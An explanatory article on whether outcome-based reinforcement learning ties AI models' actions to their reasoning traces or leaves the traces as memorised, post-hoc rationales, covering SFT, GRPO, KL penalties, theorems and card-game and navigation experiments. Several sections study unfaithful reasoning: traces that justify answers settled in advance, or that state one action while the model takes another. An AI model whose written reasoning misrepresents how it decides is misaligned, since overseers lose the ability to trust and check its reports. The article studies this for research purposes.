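# Outcome-based reinforcement learning on reasoning traces: does it tie reasoning to task success or reward memorised rationales?

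## Training a model to reason before it acts

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. For example, a model that adds long numbers may write out the carries first, and a model that steers a household robot may write where an apple is before issuing the command to pick it up. Developers commonly train such models in two stages. The model first imitates written examples of reasoning, then practises tasks by trial and error, with a score based only on whether it succeeded and not on its reasoning.

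Researchers disagree about whether this second stage makes the model use its written reasoning to decide what to do, or leaves the text as commentary beside a decision the model reaches some other way. Whether trained models cope with situations unlike their training data is a separate question, because a robot could do well in a kitchen it has never seen without using anything it writes.

### Imitating demonstrations

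*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulator of household chores in which an agent acts through short text commands and receives a description of what it sees after each one. A typical task is to put a washed apple in the fridge, which requires finding an apple, washing it at the sink and carrying it to the fridge. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) still uses this simulator. At every step, a language model must write some reasoning followed by one command, and an attempt ends when the model completes the task or after 50 steps.

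A demonstration is a stored example of a task with its reasoning trace and its correct answer or action. Suppose a robot is standing at a counter with an apple on it. The stored trace reads: "The apple is on the counter and has not been washed. I will pick it up and take it to the sink." The stored action is to take the apple. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce this example one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It treats tokens in the trace and the action alike, and never checks whether the apple reaches the sink. After many such examples, the model will produce similar reasoning and a similar action in a similar kitchen.

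If the scene alone is enough to predict the right command, the model can learn to produce both the reasoning paragraph and the command from the scene, without basing the command on the reasoning.

Recordings of robots usually contain images and movements but no reasoning, so the reasoning has to be added. People can write the traces, but this is expensive, and more often a stronger model writes them. In *ERA* (2025), models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o write a trace for every step of an existing recording: a description of the scene, a look back for errors, and a plan. In *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), Yin, Lin and colleagues had a large model annotate only the moments when a robot's gripper opened or closed, then trained a smaller model to annotate the frames in between. Both methods add the reasoning after the action has been recorded.

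A model can also supply its own traces. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a fairly small language model ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and answers for thousands of questions. They trained the original model on only the traces that ended in a correct answer, then repeated the loop. The resulting model scored 68.8% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. For questions the model kept getting wrong, they also showed it the right answer, asked for a justification, and trained on that justification with the hint removed. Accuracy rose to 72.5%. Because these added traces justified answers the model had already been shown, the gain makes it harder to read a trace as a record of how the model got to its answer.

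### Rewarding success

Zelikman and colleagues note that keeping only the successes is already a crude form of reward. An outcome reward makes this explicit. It is a score that depends only on whether the final answer or action succeeded, not on the reasoning trace. For the apple task, a program inspects the simulated kitchen at the end and gives 1 point if a washed apple is in the fridge and 0 otherwise.

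In outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome RL), the model generates its own attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the robot tries the apple task eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and succeeds three times, the average reward is 3/8. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so each success has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure −0.375. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts, both traces and commands, and lowers it for the failures. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used method that compares attempts at the same task like this. When a program can check the result, outcome RL is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

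Suppose that in one of the successful attempts the model wrote that the apple was already clean, then washed it anyway. The reward is still 1, so training makes both the false sentence and the correct command more likely. Over thousands of attempts, such accidents should cancel out only if the model's statements affect its commands, because false statements should then do harm more often than good.

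For years before 2025, developers of chat assistants had trained models by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards that encoded human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the version with reasoning traces and checkable answers popular. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with one reward for correct answers and another for placing the reasoning between the right markers. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

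For R1 itself, the developers therefore added an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. They collected R1-Zero traces that ended in correct answers. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Training on a few thousand such examples improved the model's conversational style but made it worse at mathematics. It solved 59.0% of the same problems after imitation and 74.0% after the reinforcement learning that followed. Further rounds of both brought it to 79.8%.

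*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR on reasoning traces as a standard part of training language models. The method has spread to agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, including vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output movements for a robot or vehicle. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) follows the recipe of data from a teacher model, then SFT, then outcome RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) adds a loop similar to STaR's. It filters the attempts of an RL-trained model, retrains a fresh copy on those that remain, and finishes with another round of RL.

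### Two hypotheses

A model that reasons before it acts first draws a reasoning trace *z* from p(*z* | *x*), where *x* is the task and the current observation. It then draws an action *a* from p(*a* | *x*, *z*). Nothing in this setup forces the action to depend on the trace, because the model still has access to *x* when it chooses the action.

The dependence hypothesis holds that rewarding success makes the action depend on the reasoning. After outcome RL, a different *z* would lead to a different action, and the traces the model actually writes would lead to better actions. The argument is that the model succeeds more often when it writes a sound plan and follows it than when it plans badly or ignores its plan, so training strengthens both the planning and the following. Yin and colleagues defend this view for robot arms, arguing that imitation alone yields a "passive narrative" and that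 outcome RL turns it into "a functional planning signal".

According to the bypass hypothesis, the model can earn the reward without relying on its reasoning trace. Then p(*a* | *x*, *z*) stays nearly the same whatever the model writes, and the trace remains a memorised rationale that repeats learned patterns or justifies an already fixed answer without affecting what the model does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, ask whether a driving model learns to "route around the reasoning trace". Yu and colleagues describe models that have in effect settled on an answer before writing the first word of reasoning. The selection argument does not apply to such a model, because training raises or lowers the probability of each trace based on results that the trace did not affect. Working with card-game and household agents, Wei, Yang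 and colleagues (2025) add in *GTR* that the trace is much longer than the action, so most of what the model writes goes unsupervised.

If the dependence hypothesis is right, removing the trace should lower a model's success rate more after outcome RL than before it. If the bypass hypothesis is right, success can rise while that drop stays the same or shrinks, and a model that never wrote traces in training should do about as well. Each hypothesis may hold for some tasks and not others, because a model has far more use for a plan in a long calculation than in a chore whose next step is obvious from the scene.

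### What "memorisation" means

People who say that a model has merely memorised its reasoning may have any of three failures in mind.

A model may learn only to copy the style of its training traces. For example, a robot may write fluent sentences about counters and sinks because its demonstrations contained them, even though it would issue the same commands without them. Yin and colleagues make this criticism of robot models trained by SFT alone. Style can also be a product decision. DeepSeek's developers gave R1 its first-person voice because users find it engaging, and they warn that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects their own engineering and may invite unwarranted trust.

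Another failure is applying a rule learned in training where it no longer holds. If the fridge stood to the left of the sink in every training kitchen, the robot may turn left in a kitchen where the fridge is on the right. Such a difference between training and test conditions is called distribution shift. Shridhar and colleagues measured its effect by testing agents both in rooms from the training set and in new ones. Their agent learned by imitation in a text-only version of the chores and wrote no reasoning. In the visual simulator, it completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in unfamiliar ones. This failure is compatible with the dependence hypothesis, since a robot may write "the fridge is on the left" and turn left because it wrote that.

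Finally, a model may recall an answer and justify it afterwards. Zelikman and colleagues found traces of roughly this form: the answer must have a certain property, option B has that property, therefore the answer is B. The model gave no reason to think B had the property, yet B was correct. A blind guess among five options is right about a fifth of the time, so a filter that checks only answers will accept many unsupported arguments.

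### Functional and faithful reasoning

In their work on driving, Foutter and colleagues distinguish two properties that a good trace might have. Functional reasoning improves task performance, while faithful reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer or action. A trace can have either property without the other, as two more kitchen examples show.

Suppose the robot writes, "The apple is dirty, so I will take it to the sink," but would write this about any apple, clean or dirty, because every apple in its training data needed washing. Having the word "sink" in the text helps the robot get the next few commands right, so deleting the sentence lowers its success rate. The reasoning is functional but not faithful, since dirt had nothing to do with the decision.

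Now suppose the robot writes that the apple is probably in the microwave, goes there for that reason, finds nothing and runs out of steps. If it hadn't written that sentence, it would have gone to the counter out of habit and found the apple. The trace faithfully records why the robot chose the microwave, but writing it caused the robot to fail the task.

The dependence hypothesis is mainly a claim about functional reasoning, so evidence for it does not establish that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Agreement between the trace and the action does not establish this either. If a driving model writes that it will slow down and then speeds up, its trace is clearly unfaithful. But a model can also write a consistent trace while computing the action in some other way, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure.

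### Ways of testing the link

The simplest test is to put the robot in a kitchen with a new layout and see whether it still succeeds. This detects rules that the model has carried over from training. The test alone doesn't show whether the robot's success depends on the trace, because a skill that doesn't rely on the trace can also transfer to a new kitchen.

A masking test removes the reasoning trace at test time and measures how much performance falls. A large fall suggests that the model was using the trace, though part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar format if the model never practised acting without one. A small fall is ambiguous too, since the model may use the trace when it has one but still do well without it. In a finer version of the test, Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its eventual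 answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. If the two barely differ from the start, the rest of the trace had little effect, whereas a large difference shows that the text changed the answer's probability, though the reasoning could still be bad.

Researchers can also replace the trace with something else. Yin and colleagues found that random text did their robot far more harm than no text. They attribute this to the robot following a coherent trace when there is one and otherwise relying on a learned link from images to movements. Replacement therefore shows that the model is affected by whatever text it is given, but it is weak evidence that the original trace was helping, because random text can disrupt a model that didn't need the trace.

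Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a second model without any trace. Yu and colleagues trained one to answer straight after the question and left the rest of the training unchanged. If it does as well as the model that reasons, the task did not require written reasoning. The reasoning model may still depend on its trace, however, because the two models may have found different solutions. If the reasoning model does better, that is not conclusive either, because traces might help a model learn during training but do little afterwards.

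The last kind of test checks whether another language model can recover the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model reaches the same answer both times, they count the trace as sufficient. A trace that fails is too vague to check, but one that passes may still skip steps. The model that wrote the trace may also never have used it, since a justification written afterwards can be as clear as a real derivation.

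## What each training stage rewards

A policy is the rule by which a model picks its outputs. With the trace *z*, action *a* and input *x* from before, it is a product of two factors:

p(*z*, *a* | *x*) = p(*z* | *x*) × p(*a* | *x*, *z*)

Yin and colleagues use the same split for their robot arm. They expect the second factor to be easier to learn than a direct mapping from images to movements, because a written plan narrows down a vague instruction. The plan helps only if the model uses it to choose the movement.

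### Imitation

The standard SFT loss, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it, adds up −log p(token | input, earlier tokens) over every token of a stored response. If the response consists of a trace *z* followed by an action *a*, the sum splits in two:

SFT loss = −log p(*z* | *x*) − log p(*a* | *x*, *z*)

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all demonstrations. The first term falls as the stored trace becomes more probable, and the second falls as the stored action becomes more probable after that trace. Neither term depends on what the model would do after a different trace.

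Suppose that in every demonstration with an apple on the counter, the robot takes the apple. One model uses only the scene and gives this action a probability of 0.99 regardless of the trace. Another copies the action from the trace and also gives it 0.99. Both have an action loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the SFT loss can't distinguish them, and training may produce either model or some mixture. Copying the action could be easier to learn, since traces often name it.

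Imitation can teach a model to use its trace when the input doesn't determine the action. Suppose the kitchen has two sinks, the demonstrators used each half the time, and the trace mentions which one. From the scene alone, the model can only guess, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), but reading the trace brings the loss close to zero. In general, reading the trace can reduce the loss by at most the conditional mutual information between trace and action, which measures how much information the trace adds about the action beyond the input and is zero when the input determines the action.

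*EKLAV* (2026) roughly measures the link between traces and verdicts after imitation, in models that read a set of tables and judge which are relevant. It calculates how much the uncertainty about a model's verdict falls once we know how often the trace mentioned a table and how recently it last did so. SFT on a teacher's traces, which trained the traces most directly, gave the lowest figure of four conditions, at 14%, compared with 26% for a method that supervised only the answers. Counting mentions is crude, and a correlation doesn't show that the text caused the verdict.

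According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, another problem is that stored solutions may be terser than the model's own reasoning or written in a different style. A model, especially a small one, may then learn the format without learning to find such solutions itself.

### Comparing attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with one formula. Both adjust the log-probability of each token in proportion to a weight. In SFT, the tokens come from demonstrations and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, they come from the model's own attempts, and the weight depends mainly on the advantage, so it can be negative.

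GRPO takes an attempt's reward minus the group average, as in the apple example earlier, and also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, a success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a failure has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The rarer a success is, the larger its advantage. At a success rate of 90%, a success has an advantage of only 0.33, while a failure has −3. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal.

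Training then maximises the average over tokens of

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* )

where *ρ* is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. The clip function holds *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *ε* = 0.2, raising a token in a successful attempt from probability 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. It has no bearing on which tokens deserve credit.

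GRPO with outcome rewards gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Yin and colleagues apply this rule to reasoning and action tokens together. If a successful attempt contains 60 reasoning tokens and 7 action tokens, all 67 get an advantage of 1.73, even if some of the reasoning is irrelevant to the task. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from that step onward. Unlike outcome RL, this requires a reliable judge of reasoning. Yin and colleagues also add a small reward for formatting the trace correctly, which keeps the model writing traces whether or not they help.

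### When success teaches the trace

Giving every sentence in an attempt equal credit can still favour useful sentences, because they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. The credit for a sentence that doesn't affect success cancels out on average.

A small example makes this exact. The apple is dirty, and the correct action is to go to the sink. The robot writes either "the apple is dirty" or "the apple is clean", each with probability 0.5. After the first sentence it goes to the sink with probability 0.9, and after the second with probability 0.1. If *q* is the probability of the true sentence, the success rate is

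*J* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

A network sets *q* through an internal score *θ*, with *q* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*), and the slope of *q* with respect to *θ* is *q*(1 − *q*). The gradient of the success rate is therefore

d*J*/d*θ* = *q*(1 − *q*) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

Because it is positive, training makes the true sentence more common.

Now suppose the robot goes to the sink half the time whichever sentence it wrote. The difference in brackets becomes zero, and so does the gradient on the choice of sentence. But the action has its own score, with a gradient of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Success climbs from 50% towards 100% while the robot still writes half the time that the apple is clean. With a limited number of attempts, the credit for the sentence cancels only approximately, so the text can also drift. This is one possible cause of the collapsed reasoning that Wei and colleagues found in card-game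 agents.

On average, outcome reward strengthens an existing link between sentence and action but does not by itself create one. If the robot has a separate action score after each sentence and both start at 50%, each has a gradient of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 towards the sink, so they rise together and no difference opens up. Sampling noise might produce a small difference, which training could then amplify.

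Outcome-based reinforcement learning can also weaken the link between the robot's reasoning and its actions, by rewarding the robot when it writes that the apple is clean but goes to the sink anyway. In the first version of the example, the gradient towards this mismatch is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, much smaller than the 0.2 on the choice of sentence. This suggests that training will mostly correct the text before it teaches the robot to ignore it.

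*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier methods where this balance may be worse, because they train the model on the reference answer with full weight after every trace, however bad. If a trace concludes that there are 7 apples and the right answer is 6, these methods still train the model to answer 6. In the dirty-apple example, the gradient towards the mismatch would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, ten times as large. Zhou and colleagues instead weight the answer term by the probability of the right answer given the trace, so poor traces contribute little. They hypothesise that the earlier methods scored worse because of the damage done by full weighting.

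Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version for GRPO. Let *c* be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, *α* the chance of a correct answer after a correct trace, and *β* the chance after an incorrect one. For large groups, the expected advantages are

correct trace: (1 − *c*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*
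incorrect trace: −*c*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward. With the dirty apple these come to 0.8 and −0.8. The proof assumes that *α* is greater than *β*, which Wen and colleagues justify by the logical habits that models acquire from large amounts of text. So the theorem has the link between trace and answer as a premise, and when *α* equals *β* both advantages are zero.

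The premise is plausible for mathematics, where Wen and colleagues tested it. They had a language model judge the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct trace and a correct answer. By this measure, the model solved more problems after outcome RL than before, whether it had one attempt or 1,024. This is good evidence that correct traces became more common, but weaker evidence that the answers depend on them.

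### The pull towards imitated text

If the reward does not favour one kind of trace over another, what the trace looks like is often determined by a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(p_new/p_reference) over the new model's outputs.

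Mroueh derives the best possible policy under this penalty, ignoring clipping:

p_new(output) ∝ p_reference(output) × e^(*A*/*b*)

where *b* is the penalty coefficient. At a success rate of 25%, the advantages of a success and a failure differ by 2.31. With *b* = 1, one round of optimisation multiplies the odds of success by e^2.31, or about 10, and success rises from 25% to 77%. But all successful outputs get the same factor. Suppose the SFT model writes a flowery trace nine times as often as a plain one, and both succeed. After this round the ratio is still nine to one. A fluent trace after outcome RL may therefore be a leftover from the demonstrations, and tells us little about whether the model uses it.

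The penalty may also favour changing the action over changing the reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that GRPO adds up the penalty token by token, so shifting a few answer tokens incurs a much smaller penalty than shifting a long trace. Its proof concerns a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, but the difference in penalty is the same when a program checks correctness. The model therefore incurs less penalty by changing only the action, provided the action can improve without better reasoning. If the action depends on the trace, the higher reward can still outweigh the penalty for rewriting the trace.

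The penalty does not protect variety either. A model that collapses onto a single template, to which the SFT model gave probability 0.5, diverges from the SFT model by only ln 2, or 0.69. *ARMOR* (2026) gives this as the reason the usual penalty fails to stop models from settling on a few "shortcut" outputs that the reference model already favoured. In Mroueh's ideal solution, successful outputs keep their old proportions, but real training works from samples and can lose some of these outputs.

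Some developers drop the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that this suits models without prior SFT, but that the penalty stabilises training after SFT. Because the penalty can come to dominate as training continues, the method periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. The text can then move further from the original demonstrations.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift as the divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that SFT keeps drift below a fixed limit, because the demonstrations are a fixed target, whereas a reward for correct answers alone sets no limit. In one of their examples, a small model trained by outcome RL on school mathematics confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

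Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so a model that becomes certain of the right answer drifts by definition. They acknowledge that the trace need not change at all, and that the theorem does not establish how much drift a practical level of success requires.

### From single steps to chains

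Real traces contain many steps, and a step may help only if later ones are also right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses this by dividing the chance of success if the model makes a certain choice at a certain step by the chance of success if it doesn't. Training makes the choice more common when this ratio is above 1 and less common when it is below 1. The ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for "the apple is dirty" and 1 for a sentence that has no effect on the action.

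How fast a model learns depends on how the ratio changes with the length of the chain. If each wrong step halves the chance of success, the ratio for a right step is at least 2 however long the chain is. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a training time growing roughly with the square of the chain's length is then sufficient. In other tasks, a right step helps only if every other step is right too. An example is parity, where the model must work out whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If the model starts by choosing at random, the ratio for 20 bits exceeds 1 by about two millionths, and learning time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

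Outcome RL can also settle on wrong steps. In another of their examples, the model receives the digit 1 or 2 at random and writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward, while writing 2, 2 earns it only if the given digit was 1. Let *p* be the initial chance of writing a 1 at each step. Starting with a 1 then succeeds with probability *p*, and starting with a 2 succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2, so starting with a 1 is more likely to succeed only if *p* is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that below 1/3, training converges on writing 2, 2, which is right half the time, because the starting model too rarely follows a first 1 with a second.

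Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, use a similar idea to address a dispute about whether outcome RL teaches anything new. In a blog post, they argue that with short traces and narrow training data, it mostly makes a model repeat solutions it could already find. But models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, so attempts that guess, check and revise succeed more often. By rewarding those attempts, training can combine skills the model already had into chains far longer than it would originally have written.

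### A task that needs a trace

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can lead a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reason. The task uses two chains of points, such as A→B→C→D and E→F→G→H. The model sees the arrows in jumbled order and a starting point, say B, and must name the end of that chain, D. It writes one point at a time until it writes D or H, and gets a reward of 1 for D and 0 for H.

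The paper first shows that the model can't skip the trace. Under a standard conjecture about what limited-depth circuits can compute, any transformer with a fixed number of layers falls short of full accuracy on some version of the task if it must answer at once or after a fixed number of intermediate steps. This rules out the bypass hypothesis by construction, but it doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning, since a model could wander back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching the end and earn the same reward.

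The main theorem concerns a one-layer transformer trained only on whether the final point is right. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the arrows in a time that grows with the square of the chain's length. At every step it moves forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired, even from starting points further back than any in training. A second theorem shows that if every training example starts far from the end, at a distance proportional to the chain's length, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for an exponentially long time.

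The dirty-apple calculation helps explain the difference. From C, one step forward ends the attempt in success, while a jump elsewhere leaves about a 50% chance of success, so the reward clearly favours the step forward. From the start of a long chain, an untrained model will almost certainly jump elsewhere before it reaches an end. Its chance of success is then about 50% whatever its first step was, so the reward carries almost no information about that step. The model can learn the step from easy examples and then repeat it.

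The proof relies on two favourable assumptions. The network computes each new point from the arrows and the point it has just written, so the trace affects what follows from the start. The untrained model also moves forward somewhat more often than backward. Both assumptions fit the view that outcome reward amplifies an existing link. Other assumptions simplify the mathematics: the network uses a simplified form of attention, only part of it learns, and training follows exact average gradients. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues could relax most of these without changing the result.

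They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on jumbled systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. The table shows its accuracy at difficulty 15, where difficulty reflects how much reasoning the answer takes.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on difficulties 1 to 10, all easier than the test problems, did far better than the model trained only on problems as hard as the test. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a version where the relevant variables form a single chain, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then calculated forward along it. These results support the theory's prediction about training data. They are weaker evidence about tasks that a model can solve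 without a trace, such as some of the forty puzzle tasks discussed later, because the theorem excludes them.

### When worked examples are rare

Imitation and outcome RL can differ even when the demonstrations contain everything the model needs. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies a parity task. The input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction *p* of the training examples show the running product after each number, and the rest give only the answer.

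Multiplying the running product by the next number is easy to learn, but getting the answer in one step is very hard. After imitation, the model therefore writes out the steps with probability *p*, the same rate as in its training data, and is right when it does. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time, so at *p* = 0.25 its accuracy is 62.5%. If it always picks the most probable next token, it does no better than chance whenever *p* is below 1/3, because stopping early is then more probable than going on.

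Now keep only the correct attempts and train on those, as in STaR. All the worked-out attempts survive and half the guesses do, so the share of worked-out attempts changes from *p* to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

Each round doubles the odds of working out the steps. A starting share of 25% rises to 40% after one round, past the threshold of 1/3. A starting share of 5% rises to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%, passing the threshold in the fourth round. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified model follows this path, and that imitation and RL together need only a moderate amount of training unless worked examples are exponentially rare.

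The proof uses a reward that checks the written steps as well as the answer, so it doesn't cover pure outcome reward. But in experiments with small transformers and lists of 50 numbers, GRPO had the same effect when it rewarded only the answer. Imitation left accuracy near 50% after more than ten million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% within a few rounds, while typical responses grew from 1 token to 50. Starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes failed even though responses got longer, presumably because the model hadn't yet learned the steps properly.

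Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, the model quickly caught up with one trained on worked solutions for every problem, then overtook it. Its traces at first imitated the few worked solutions it had seen, but looked quite different by the end. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the later gains drew on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

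## Card arithmetic and street navigation: imitation against reinforcement learning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained copies of a model on a card game and a navigation task, some by imitation and others by outcome RL, and then changed the rules of both tasks. The copies trained by RL performed better under the new rules. The paper's title became a slogan for the difference between the two training stages, and researchers have since argued about whether the claim is true and why.

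### Two tasks with changeable rules

The card game, GeneralPoints, is similar to the one in which Wei and colleagues saw reasoning collapse. The model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's value exactly once. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. Each prompt includes the rule that applies. The model responds with three short fields for the cards, their values and the equation, so the list of values is the only reasoning it writes down.

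The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real street scenes. The model follows written directions, such as turning left at a certain restaurant, one action at a time. Before each action, it writes what it observes and which instruction applies. In training it turns by compass direction ("northeast"), but in the test it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

Both tasks have a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues could also change how the cards and streets looked. For the card task, they trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones. For navigation, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

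The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta. A first round of SFT taught it the tasks and the response format. One copy then received more SFT and another received RL, with equal computation. The RL method was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which predates GRPO and compares each attempt with a learned prediction of the reward instead of the group average that GRPO uses.

During RL, a program called a verifier checks each response. If the response is wrong, the model sees it again with an error message and can retry, with up to five checks in the card game and two in navigation. A correct equation earns the model 5 points, and a failure loses it between 1 and 3. In navigation, every correct action earns a point, so the reward is for single steps rather than whole routes. The model also loses 1.5 points if it misreads the cards in an image or misses a landmark. In the image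 versions, the reward is not purely outcome-based, because part of it depends on what the model writes before its answer.

### Scores after the change

| Change between training and test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Face-card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Left and right, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
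| Left and right, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities worldwide | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two "left and right" rows give the share of single steps the model took correctly. RL raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The contrast is greatest in text navigation, where SFT almost eliminated an ability the starting model had.

The card results are much weaker. After RL the model solved 3.5 more hands per hundred under the new values but still failed 85% of them. Retries seem to account for much of the gain, since a hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check, RL improved the score by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten checks. The SFT demonstrations contained no retries, which seems to put SFT at a disadvantage. Adding failed attempts and error messages to them did not help, and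 SFT still made the model worse under the new rule.

The visual results in the last row cover only 18 routes. The percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 completed routes, so RL's gain is large but SFT's loss is a single route. RL also made the model better at reading the cards in an image, while SFT made it worse. RL training penalised misreadings, which directly encouraged this improvement.

Every RL run on the text cards failed without an initial round of SFT. The Llama model rambled or began writing a Python program to search for solutions, so the verifier could not find an answer to reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had succeeded without imitation, but it started from a different model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that when training data were scarce or rewards unreliable, a small Llama model learned substantially from RL only after SFT on explicit reasoning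 traces, and SFT on the answers alone was not enough.

Too much SFT was also a problem. Chu and colleagues applied RL to a navigation model whose accuracy under the new directions was below 1% after SFT, and it never recovered. When told to choose between left and right, it kept answering "northwest". The RL training also used the compass rule, so a model that ignored the list of permitted actions could earn the same reward as one that read it.

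### From rules to reasoning

These experiments measure whether a model can apply a new rule, but they provide little evidence about whether its written reasoning contributes to doing so. If the SFT model wrongly lists a king as 10 and then builds an equation with 10, the equation still follows from the list. As with the robot that always turns left for the fridge, this failure is compatible with the dependence hypothesis. Likewise, if the RL model lists the king as 13 and uses 13, it may have taken the number from its list or directly from the prompt.

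Chu and colleagues did not test which. One way to test this would be to change the 13 to a 10 after the model has written its list and see whether the equation changes too. The list is also a very short trace. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the demonstrations contained no long reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that write pages before answering.

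### Ignored instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They too saw SFT performance collapse when the rules changed. They argue that the model learned to ignore the sentence defining the face cards because it was identical in every training prompt and so gave no information about which equation to write.

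To check this, they gave models the new rule but marked the answers by the old one. A Llama model trained on answers alone scored 68% on this misleading test, close to its 71% on the ordinary game, so it had ignored the new rule. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1%, so the explanation doesn't fit its behaviour in the card game.

Lin and colleagues then varied the face-card values during training, always stating them in the prompt. Separately, they added reasoning traces to the demonstrations. The table shows the results for Llama.

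| Training | Face cards all worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 64% | 6% | 0% |
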